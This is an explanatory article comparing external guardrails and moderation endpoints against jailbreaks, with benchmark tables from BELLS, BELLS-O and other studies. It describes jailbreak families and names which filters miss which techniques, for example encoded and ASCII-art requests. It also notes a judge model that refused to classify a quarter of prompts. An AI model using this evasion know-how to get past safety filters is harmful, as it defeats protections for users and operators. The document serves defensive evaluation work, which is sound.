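# How well external guardrails and moderation endpoints protect language models against jailbreaks

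## What external guardrails are and how their effect is measured

Companies that build chatbots and other products on large language models usually use two defences against misuse. The first is safety training, in which the model's developer adjusts its weights so that it refuses requests for harmful material. The second is a guardrail, a separate system that inspects what users send and what the model writes, and can block either. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model give a harmful answer that it was trained to refuse.

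A guardrail does not change the model's weights, so a company can put one around a model that it did not train and cannot modify. In *SoK*, a survey of several dozen guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say the main advantage of guardrails over retraining is that they can stop attacks without changing how the model answers everyone else. Estimates of how many harmful answers a guardrail prevents depend heavily on what researchers measure.

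### Families of jailbreak

Researchers sort jailbreaks in slightly different ways. Wang and colleagues separate single-prompt attacks from conversations and then divide the single prompts by how the attacker makes them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, add a group that hides requests inside programming tasks. Five families cover most of both lists:

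- Hand-written role-play: a person writes a prompt that wraps the request in a character or a story.
- Automatically optimised text: a search algorithm alters a string of text over many trials until the model stops refusing.
- Rewriting by another model: a second language model rephrases the request, with the target's replies as feedback.
- Encoding or translation: the attacker disguises the request in a cipher or in code, or puts it in a language that safety training covered thinly.
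- Multi-turn conversation: the attacker opens with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one in steps.

These families differ in how easily a filter can detect them. Optimised text often looks like gibberish, which is easy to spot. Every message in a multi-turn attack may be acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks one message at a time can miss the attack.

### The path of one request

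Suppose that a user sends a prompt to a company's chatbot. The input filter reads it first. If the filter flags the prompt, the model never receives it and the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model, which may still refuse because of its safety training. If the model answers, the output filter reads the answer, often together with the prompt, and either releases it to the user or puts the stock refusal in its place. Xin and colleagues write the whole path as one nested expression,

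Filter(LLM(Filter(P))),

where P is the prompt, the inner filter works on the input and the outer filter on the output. A company can also run one filter without the other. Wang and colleagues describe a third position, during the model's own computation, where a guardrail reads internal activations or gradients. That requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the web does not have.

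Commercial products leave much of this path to the customer. OpenAI returns moderation scores for the prompt and the answer along with the answer, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. The model generates its text as usual, and nothing happens to a flagged answer unless the developer's code acts on the flag. If the application streams the answer, showing it as the model produces it, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, and the user may have read it by then. If moderation fails, the developer gets an error instead of a score and has to decide what to do with the answer.

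Microsoft likewise lets customers of Prompt Shields, its attack detector, choose between blocking a request and only annotating it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers the same choice. Its *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* adds that, with two of the service's main API calls, the attack filter skips any request in which the developer has not tagged the user's text. In any of these set-ups, an accurate classifier can fail to prevent any attacks, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal this.

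### Four kinds of guardrail

A moderation endpoint is a web service that takes a text from a developer and returns scores for categories of harm. OpenAI's endpoint is free and covers 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "illicit" advice, meaning instructions for wrongdoing. It returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, plus one overall flag for the text. It can also flag a refusal that discusses the harmful subject.

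Small text classifiers are networks that read a text and output a label instead of generating text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a typical pair, with 22 million and 86 million parameters, that label a prompt "benign" or "malicious". They read at most 512 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning these in parallel. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2*, the classifier is not designed to judge a model's answers. Small classifiers are useful where a large guard model would be too expensive to run on every message. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) presents a recent family of them for real-time filtering.

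The next kind is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to act as a guard. Llama Guard 4, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists as the company's latest, has 12 billion parameters and checks both prompts and answers. Most guards of this kind learn a fixed list of harm categories in training, and a customer with a different list has to retrain them. Two newer ones accept the policy as text instead. Shieldstral, a model with 3 billion parameters that Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced in August, takes a yes-or-no question such as whether a text promotes violence. It then compares the raw values z that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

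score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The model returns a score between 0 and 1 in a single pass, and the customer sets the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text and returns a decision with its reasoning, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. This takes longer, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model where speed matters less than good, explainable labels.

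A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that a company asks whether a text is harmful, without special training for the task. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 guardrails from 17 developers, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other general models as judges, all with the same prompt. It excluded classifiers that developers build and run around their own models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because other companies cannot install them in their products.

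The four types overlap. "Endpoint" describes how a customer reaches a guardrail, and the guardrail itself can be any of the other three types. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, has used a classifier derived from GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, since 2024.

### Harmful content and attack style

Guardrails differ in what they detect. Content detectors classify text by the harm it contains, while attack detectors classify it by its resemblance to known ways of manipulating a model.

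Harmful content and the style of an attack can easily occur separately. A direct request for weapon instructions is harmful but doesn't look like an attack, while a cooking question wrapped in role-play looks like an attack but is harmless. An encoded request for weapon instructions has both features, but a content detector may fail to decode it, in which case only the attack detector can flag it before the model answers.

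OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard are content detectors. None of the endpoint's 13 categories is "jailbreak". Prompt Guard and Prompt Shields are attack detectors. Microsoft lists four classes of user attack that Prompt Shields recognises (attempts to change the system's rules, mock conversations inside a prompt, role-play, and encoding), all defined by technique rather than by the attacker's goal. Amazon sells both kinds of detector under one heading, the content filter. AWS lists its categories as hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct and prompt attack, so a customer could mistake prompt attack for another type of harm. What a prompted judge detects depends on its prompt.

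What counts as a mistake depends on whether a guardrail is meant to detect harmful intent or the form of an attack. Waibl and colleagues test for harmful intent, so they label a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless. The dedicated jailbreak detectors in their comparison raised many false alarms under this labelling, and they conclude that these detectors react to the form of an attack. A vendor could reply that the product is designed to detect that form. Such a filter might suit a bank, whose customers have no reason to send role-play prompts, but it would be a poor choice for a creative-writing service.

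### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection here means hiding instructions in material that a model processes for a user, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against that user. The user is normally the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer, but a prompt injection may succeed by leaking a file or making an unauthorised payment, without any forbidden text. Microsoft makes the same distinction between "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks", and scans for document attacks in both the user's input and the results that a model's tools return.

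Other sources define prompt injection differently. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term, complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. His definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins untrusted input to its developer's trusted prompt. That includes a user whose input overrides the developer's instructions, which is the case AWS uses the term for. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, instead class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

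Hidden instructions often use a jailbreak method, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a model card for the first version of Meta's classifier. That version had separate labels for hidden instructions and jailbreaks, but the second version labels both "malicious". A vendor's claim to stop "prompt injection" can therefore refer to at least three sets of attacks, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

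### From Perspective API to the products of 2026

Automated moderation services are older than chatbots. Google released Perspective API in 2017 to flag toxic comments, and that June The New York Times announced it would use the tool to open most of its articles to comments. By 2021, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Perspective scored what people wrote to each other, rather than attempts to trick a model into writing something.

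OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint in 2022. The first filters aimed at jailbreaks followed in 2023 and were crude. Two methods, proposed in August and September of that year, measured a prompt's perplexity, roughly how improbable its wording is to a language model, and rejected prompts above a threshold. This works against optimised gibberish but, as Wang and colleagues note, little else. Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023 and the first Prompt Guard in July 2024.

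In September 2024 OpenAI moved its moderation endpoint to a new model. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports better accuracy across languages on the company's own tests, but the addition of the two "illicit" categories mattered more for jailbreaks. Before then the endpoint had no category for instructions for committing crimes, which many jailbreak tests try to extract. That gap may partly explain a low score for the endpoint in an older study.

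Llama Guard 4 followed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. As of late 2026, Meta still documents it and Prompt Guard 2 as the current versions. OpenAI's endpoint, Prompt Shields and Bedrock Guardrails are all in service, and Shieldstral is the newest of the guards described above. Waibl and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian, PolyGuard, ShieldGemma and Lakera Guard. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration. Published test results may also become outdated, since they describe the endpoint as it was on the day of the test.

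Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. Researchers have used Perspective as a measuring instrument, including for the output of language models, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) examines what the closure means for that work.

### Four measures

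Studies of guardrails report four rates, and three of them are easy to mix up:

- Attack success rate: the share of attack attempts that end with a harmful answer reaching the user.
- Detection rate: the share of harmful or attacking texts that the guardrail flags.
- Pass rate: the share of attack attempts that the guardrail lets through, whether or not the model then complies.
- False-positive rate: the share of harmless texts that the guardrail wrongly flags.

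The last measure, how often a guardrail flags harmless texts, is necessary because a guardrail that flags every text has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The result also depends on which harmless texts the researchers choose. Wang and colleagues used ordinary instructions and a set of normal prompts from OR-Bench, another public collection. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, which tests more directly whether a filter can distinguish harm from subject matter.

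For an attack to succeed against the whole system, every filter must allow it and the answer must be harmful. With P for the prompt and R for the model's answer:

success = (input filter allows P) AND (output filter allows R) AND (R is harmful).

In most experiments, researchers use another language model to decide whether R is harmful. They run this model afterwards to score the results, and it is not part of the defence, even though it does much the same job as a prompted judge.

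Because an attack must meet every condition in the formula, the attack success rate can exceed neither the pass rate nor the success rate of the same attacks against the unguarded model. Xin and colleagues tested prompts that an automatic attack named AutoDAN had produced against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. OpenAI's endpoint let through 45% of them, but the model with no filter gave a harmful answer to only 6%, so the success rate against the guarded model could be at most 6%. Xin and colleagues also report that 6% as an attack success rate, with a label to show that it ignores the filters, so anyone comparing studies has to check whether a figure is for the model or for the system.

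### Ten attacks

People more often make the opposite error of reading a high detection rate as good protection. The table below shows two invented guardrails and ten invented attacks on a model, which refuses seven of the attacks by itself.

| Attack | Model without a guardrail | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses | flags | allows |
| 2 | refuses | flags | allows |
| 3 | refuses | flags | allows |
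| 4 | refuses | flags | flags |
| 5 | refuses | flags | allows |
| 6 | refuses | flags | allows |
| 7 | refuses | flags | allows |
| 8 | harmful answer | flags | flags |
| 9 | harmful answer | allows | flags |
| 10 | harmful answer | allows | flags |
| Detection rate | – | 80% | 40% |
| Pass rate | – | 20% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 20% | 0% |

Guardrail A has twice the detection rate of guardrail B and prevents one harmful answer where B prevents three. Seven of A's eight detections are attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Only the detections among attacks 8 to 10 reduce harm. If d is the detection rate among the attacks that would otherwise have worked, then

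attack success rate with guardrail = attack success rate without it × (1 − d).

For A, d is one third, so the product is 30% × (1 − 1/3) = 20%. For B, d is 1, so the product is zero. The overall detection rate is the average of d and the detection rate among failed attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. The better the model is at refusing, the more weight the failed attacks have. A benchmark that feeds prompts to a guardrail with no model behind it measures only this average, which is not enough to calculate d.

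## Benchmarks that test guardrails on their own

The simplest way to compare guardrails is to run the same harmful and harmless texts through each one and count how many of each it flags. These tests don't use the model being guarded, so researchers don't have to generate answers or decide which are harmful, and they can test dozens of products.

### Known jailbreaks flagged, plain questions missed

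In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used an independent test called BELLS to compare five guardrails on the market (Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard) with six general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. Every judge received the same short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The tests ran in January and February 2025, so the judges were models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

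The dataset starts from 990 plain prompts: 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful, with the harmful ones spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm. The team then disguised these prompts with known jailbreak methods to get more than 5,000 adversarial ones. Among the disguised harmful requests, 3,557 use a story or role-play template, 548 alter the text itself, for example with a cipher, and 60 come from an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. The overall jailbreak detection rate weights these groups at about 70%, 19% and 11%, so it mostly measures how well a guardrail detects template attacks.

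Mariaccia and colleagues appear to have swapped two column headings in their main results table. As printed, the table shows LLM Guard detecting 79.9% of plain harmful prompts and 0.2% of jailbreaks. But their breakdown of the plain prompts by type of harm shows LLM Guard with a detection rate of zero in nine of the 11 categories, and the averages for the other products also fit the opposite order. The table below swaps the headings back.

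| Guardrail | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (judge) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 (judge) | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge) | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 (judge) | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large (judge) | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
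| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard flagged about four in five jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request in plain words. Prompt Guard missed every plain question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both did well on some elaborate jailbreaks but failed on simple encodings. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that these guardrails respond to the surface patterns of jailbreaks they were trained on and very little to what a prompt asks for.

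To rank the systems they combine the three rates into one score:

score = ¼ × (detection rate on jailbreaks) + ¼ × (detection rate on plain harmful prompts) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate).

All six judges scored higher than all five products. The judges ranged from 0.926 for GPT-4 to 0.825 for Mistral Large, just above NeMo at 0.820. LLM Guard scored 0.700 and Prompt Guard 0.646; a filter that never flags anything would score 0.5. The paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones, and the paper recommends building guardrails on top of strong general models.

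The comparison is less clean than the ranking suggests. The tested version of NeMo, the best of the market products, was itself a prompted judge that used GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are attack detectors, and a vendor could fairly object that they aren't sold to catch plain questions. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that real misuse filters must handle a broad range of threats, and that testing a product outside its intended use shows buyers its limits. That seems reasonable as advice to buyers, but a chatbot's safety training already handles many blunt requests, so a company that adds an attack detector may lose little when the detector ignores them. The failure on encoded requests is harder to excuse, because encoding is a form of attack.

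The original study tested only one dedicated content detector, Llama Guard 4, and only on the plain prompts. It flagged about 63% of them on average, fewer than any of the judges did. One model's result is weak evidence about guard models in general, and the follow-up study, which included more of them, reached a different result.

### Content moderation: the gap closes

BELLS-O, the 33-guardrail comparison mentioned earlier, shares an author with BELLS. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised guardrail only on its main task, except Lakera Guard, which was built for both content and attacks. Attack detectors were therefore no longer penalised for not flagging plain questions. The content test has 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, plus 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless prompt–answer pairs for output filters. The team left out borderline cases and ran nearly every system five times.

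| Guardrail | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b (judge) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 91.3% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 93.9% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 (judge) | 89.5% | 95.4% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 74.1% | 69.9% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
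| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (judge) | 74.0% | 91.3% | 0.0% | not timed |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The best specialised guardrails did as well as the best judges here. Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, is too small to be statistically significant, and the same goes for every difference between the two types at the top of the output ranking. (Qwen3Guard's figure counts its middle label, "controversial", as harmful. Without that, it would flag 82.3% of harmful prompts.)

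Newer products explain only part of the change since BELLS. Mariaccia and colleagues did not include WildGuard in their BELLS tests, although this open guard model from AllenAI had been available since 2024 and could flag more than nine in ten of these prompts. The guard model they did include, Llama Guard 4, ranked near the bottom in BELLS and again in BELLS-O. The earlier conclusion about specialised guardrails therefore depended a good deal on which ones the team chose.

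The two studies also define harm differently. BELLS had a category for unqualified expert advice that BELLS-O lacks. In that category, the judges flagged between 3% and 30% of prompts, and Llama Guard 4 did best with 47%. Such low scores from every system suggest a disagreement over policy more than a failure of detection.

Products from well-known companies do not always rank near the top. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 95% of the prompts about physical harm but only 38% of those about manipulation, which includes scams and phishing, and 46% of those about privacy violations. Microsoft's text-moderation service, which the team could run only once, flagged 93% of the sexual content, 90% of the hate speech and 7% of the requests for help with malware and hacking. These gaps probably reflect the harms each company chose to cover. Customers who rely on the overall detection rate could easily buy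 a filter that performs poorly on the category they need.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged far more of the harmful answers than of the harmful prompts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 64.6% of the prompts and 92.1% of the answers. An answer full of instructions is more clearly harmful than a short question. However, the test answers were unusually blunt. Waibl and colleagues produced them with an uncensored model instructed to be as harmful as possible, so output filters may do worse on answers from a jailbroken commercial model.

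### Jailbreaks: the wrapper and the request

For the jailbreak test, the team took 720 of their short requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, and disguised each in up to nine ways. These cover 13 techniques, because five kinds of role-play and psychological pressure count as one way. Discarding 74 failed translations left 6,406 prompts. The team also added 9,069 prompts from BET, a tool that stacks several disguises on one request, and two public collections, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts. The second collection consists of prompts from real use. The team tested 19 systems: five attack detectors and 14 judges.

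Disguising harmless requests as well as harmful ones lets the researchers test whether a guardrail responds to the request or to the disguise. A guardrail that responds to the request should flag the harmful version and pass the harmless one. If it flags both at the same rate, it is responding to the disguise. The BELLS ranking could not show this because Mariaccia and colleagues had left disguised harmless requests out of their score as too ambiguous.

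Each cell in the next table shows the share of harmful prompts a system flagged, then the share of harmless prompts it flagged. The first column of results is an average over the collections, and the other columns cover the team's own set.

| Guardrail | All jailbreak sets | Role-play and pressure | Encoding | Request placed among harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% / 82% | 99% / 94% | 75% / 58% | 92% / 49% |
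| PIGuard | 73% / 59% | 91% / 94% | 80% / 79% | 7% / 5% |
| LLM Guard | 63% / 50% | 52% / 63% | 55% / 43% | 52% / 62% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52% / 31% | 69% / 62% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (judge) | 91% / 16% | 95% / 19% | 94% / 0% | 93% / 1% |
| GPT-5.4 (judge) | 86% / 13% | 92% / 12% | 92% / 2% | 92% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (judge) | 78% / 14% | 67% / 10% | 98% / 81% | 82% / 0% |

Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate, but it also flags 82% of harmless requests once they are in a jailbreak wrapper. For role-play, none of the four attack detectors in the table distinguishes much between harmful and harmless requests, and LLM Guard and PIGuard flag the harmless ones more often than the harmful ones. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 70.5% of the harmful role-play prompts and 70.0% of the harmless ones.

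PIGuard classifies most encoded prompts as attacks whatever they contain, while Prompt Guard 2 classifies all of them as ordinary text. Both errors seem to occur because neither model decodes the request. GPT-5.2 does, since it flags 94% of the harmful encoded requests and none of the harmless ones.

The judges have weaknesses too. The typical judge flagged 44% of harmless requests placed inside fake configuration files, which often include instructions for the model to drop its rules. Whether these flags are mistakes again depends on whether a guardrail should judge intent or form. Claude's figures also need to be read with caution because Anthropic's own classifiers sometimes stopped the judge before it could answer, and Waibl and colleagues count each stop as a flag. Without these stops, Sonnet 4.6's average false-positive rate would drop from 14.4% to 3.5%, so the table partly measures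 Anthropic's classifiers.

Attack detectors flag more harmful prompts when disguises are stacked, as expected if they respond to form. The typical detector flagged 59% of harmful prompts with one BET disguise and 79% with three or more, while its false-positive rate rose from 52% to 77%. The judges' detection rate rose only from 85% to 89%, but their false-positive rate rose from 3% to 23%. BET's false-positive rates are rough estimates because all its harmless prompts are disguised versions of the same sentence.

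The ranking reverses on prompt injection. On two public collections, PIGuard flagged 92.1% of the injections and 0.3% of the harmless texts, while the best judge flagged 69.2% of the injections. The judges were at a disadvantage because the team asked them whether a text was harmful, and many injections in one collection contain no very harmful request. On the other collection, GPT-5.2 flagged 96% of the injections and PIGuard flagged 99%. PIGuard's false alarm rate was much higher on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, at 59%.

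### Attacks unlike the training data

A guardrail that learns what past jailbreaks look like should do worse on ones that look different. BELLS-O gives some evidence for this. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 93.1% of the In-the-Wild prompts, more than any judge, but only about 18% of the disguised requests that Waibl and colleagues wrote for the benchmark. PIGuard's rate fell from 91.8% to 53.5%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 73.6% to 83.4%. The typical attack detector did better than the typical judge on the In-the-Wild collection but worse on the other three.

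Familiarity is probably not the only reason, because people often share jailbreaks as reusable templates, and a judge asked whether a template is harmful may find no harmful request in it. Waibl and colleagues also don't know what each vendor trained on. To test familiarity directly, researchers have to train the classifiers themselves and hold some data out for testing.

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM Research trained four simple classifiers on a mix of public datasets as part of a comparison of 15 defences. They tested the classifiers first on held-back prompts from the same datasets (1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless), then on datasets not used in training (376 malicious and 10,327 harmless).

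| Classifier | Attacks flagged, familiar datasets | Attacks flagged, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier (random forest) | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% |

All four did worse on the new datasets. The detection rate of the random forest, which classifies a prompt only by the words it contains, fell by a third. DeBERTa, a small language model that several commercial attack detectors also build on, declined least, but its published precision implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% on the familiar datasets to 3% on the new ones.

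This is a fairly easy test of generalisation because many of the new prompts, though drawn from other collections, are role-play jailbreaks like those in the training data. Attackers who switch to a technique that no training set includes could evade guardrails more often, as Prompt Guard 2's near-zero scores on encoded requests suggest.

Zizzo and colleagues also ran other people's guardrails on both sets of prompts. It is unknown which set counts as familiar for these products, so the figures show only how much results differ between the sets. Protect AI's prompt-injection detector flagged 21.7% of the attacks in the first set and 55.1% in the second. Many "attacks" in the first set are plain harmful questions, which an injection detector is not meant to flag. Like IBM's own detector in the table, Protect AI's is a DeBERTa model, so the difference between their results is more likely to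 come from the training data than from the architecture. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 flagged 91.6% and 94.4% of the attacks, but IBM was testing its own product, and six out of ten of its flags in the second set were false alarms.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 17.1% and 7.4%. Zizzo and colleagues used the text model from before the 2024 upgrade, so these numbers are weak evidence about the current endpoint. A perplexity filter flagged 9.1% and 0.3%, which fits its reputation for stopping only gibberish.

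LangKit's detector matches attack styles directly. It converts a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and measures how close it is to the embeddings of known jailbreaks. The owner of such a detector can improve it quickly by adding each new jailbreak to the list, but the detector has little basis for recognizing an attack that no one has found yet. LangKit's detector flagged 40.6% of the first set and 65.4% of the second.

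Zizzo and colleagues see two ways to read their results. The public datasets may represent real jailbreaks well enough, in which case a small classifier competes with a large guard model at a fraction of the cost. Alternatively, large models may generalise better, but the public datasets are too narrow to show it. BELLS-O, published more than a year later, supports the second reading. On its purpose-built jailbreaks, the small detectors either fell far behind the judges or kept up only by also flagging harmless requests. This evidence is indirect because BELLS-O did not include the classifiers that IBM trained, and nobody has run IBM's DeBERTa on the newer prompts.

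### What makes a good judge

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models and found that the stronger model was not always better at detecting jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 flagged fewer jailbreaks than the older GPT-5.2 (86.4% against 90.5%), and Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model flagged fewer than its 3-billion-parameter one (68.3% against 74.4%). The newer or larger model had the lower false-positive rate in five of the six pairs. Stronger models seem to treat more doubtful prompts as harmless, which reduces both correct and false flags.

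NeMo's method needs a sufficiently capable model, however. Zizzo and colleagues adapted it to Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. It flagged 84.7% of the attacks in their first set, but the results imply that it also flagged about 36% of the harmless prompts there and over 60% in the second set. That is too many false positives for any company to deploy the filter. The same approach works far better with a current model.

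The wording of the instruction also affects a judge's accuracy, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. When Waibl and colleagues replaced their one-line instruction with a longer one, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on plain prompts rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. They kept the short version for every judge to avoid favouring any of them, and say that this understates Claude's performance on content moderation. A company that tunes the instruction to its chosen model could therefore do better than the published figures.

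Some judges don't always give a usable verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-20b failed to classify a quarter of the jailbreak and injection prompts, mostly because it refused to process them. Waibl and colleagues exclude these replies from the rates. In a real product, the developers would have to decide whether a missing verdict means "block" or "allow", and with one in four prompts affected, that decision would matter more than the model's accuracy.

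A judge can also score higher when the same model or a related one helped write or label the test. In an early run, Mistral's small model scored about 97% on the content prompts, well ahead of the other models, and the team became suspicious because a Mistral model had written some of them. After they paraphrased those prompts with an unrelated model, its score fell to 94% while the others barely changed. BELLS may have had a similar problem. Mariaccia and colleagues used GPT-4 for the first round of labelling, and GPT-4 then ranked first, although human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline prompts.

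### Speed and price

Every input filter adds a delay before the model starts to answer. In the jailbreak tests, Prompt Guard 2 took about 0.03 seconds per prompt and Lakera Guard 0.21, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.4, 1.25 for GPT-5.2 and 2.46 for gpt-oss-120b, which served as judges. For content moderation, the typical specialised guardrail was about five times as fast as the typical judge. Part of that gap arose because the team ran many of the specialised models on its own hardware but called most judges over the internet. Among systems called over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast.

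GPT-5.2 cost $1.05 per thousand prompts in the jailbreak tests, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 cost $0.02. A service that receives a million similar prompts a day would pay roughly $1,050 a day for GPT-5.2 and $20 for Prompt Guard 2. Two other models fall between these in price. Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 84.6% of jailbreaks and 14.1% of the harmless wrapped requests, at about $0.10 per thousand prompts and 0.66 seconds per prompt. GPT-5 mini cost about the same and flagged 81.5% of jailbreaks and 7.6% of the harmless wrapped requests.

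The cost of a guardrail that a company runs itself depends mostly on how busy its hardware is. Qwen3Guard cost about $0.13 per thousand content prompts when it handled them one at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b. Processing hundreds of prompts together on a cheaper graphics card cut the cost to less than half a cent per thousand. A small company with little traffic may therefore pay more for a small guard model than for a judge rented by the token, while a large company will pay much less.

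### Whether the flagged attacks would have worked

Waibl and colleagues argue that a guardrail should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not the attack would succeed, so they did not test whether their jailbreaks work on any particular model. For the same reason, they left out prompts optimised by an algorithm or an attacking model, since these fit the model they were made against. They also left out multi-turn attacks. Ignoring whether an attack works on a particular model also makes practical sense, because a company may replace the model behind its guardrail at any time, and an attack that fails on the old model may succeed on the new one.

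But the choice makes some results hard to interpret. ASCII art, in which the letters of a request are drawn with other characters, had the lowest detection rate of the techniques in BELLS-O, with the typical judge flagging 10% of these prompts. Missing the rest is a serious weakness if the guarded model can read the drawings, but doesn't matter if it can't. A judge's failure to read them doesn't show that a chatbot would fail too, because the team ran the judges with as little reasoning as each model allowed, and a chatbot that reasons at length might decode them.

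The ranking depends on whether the ASCII-art prompts count. Lakera Guard flagged 85.7% of the harmful prompts in the team's own jailbreak set, and GPT-5.2 flagged 84.4%. Without the ASCII-art prompts, GPT-5.2 would flag about 94% and Lakera Guard about 91%.

Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer prompts they classify as harmful, so researchers can't infer from a judge's verdicts which attacks the same model would refuse as a chatbot. They have to send the attacks to the guarded model and read its responses.

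## How far harmful answers fall when a guardrail is added, and why the drop is often small

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, first without a guardrail and then behind each of 13 guardrail set-ups. On its own, the model gave a harmful answer to 23.7% of the attacks. That rate fell to 22.7% with Llama Guard checking the prompts, to 14.3% with WildGuard, and to 13.5% with GuardReasoner, the best of the 13. GuardReasoner is a guard model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

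### Nine sets of attacks on one model

These percentages are averages over nine sets of attacks. One set has 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks collected from the internet, another has 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and a third, ActorAttack, has 600 multi-turn attacks. The other six disguise the same 100 harmful requests in different ways. GCG and AutoDAN optimise the text with an algorithm. TAP and LLM-Fuzzer have another language model rewrite prompts, and DrAttack splits a request into parts that look less harmful. In X-Teaming, several AI agents plan a conversation together and revise it as they go.

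GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. An attack could therefore count as a failure even if the answer contained some usable detail.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attempts passed | Harmful answers, nine sets | Harmful answers, without X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard | prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% | 14.2% |
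| Prompt Guard | prompts | 59.7% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| WildGuard | prompts | 35.2% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| GuardReasoner | prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% | 3.6% |
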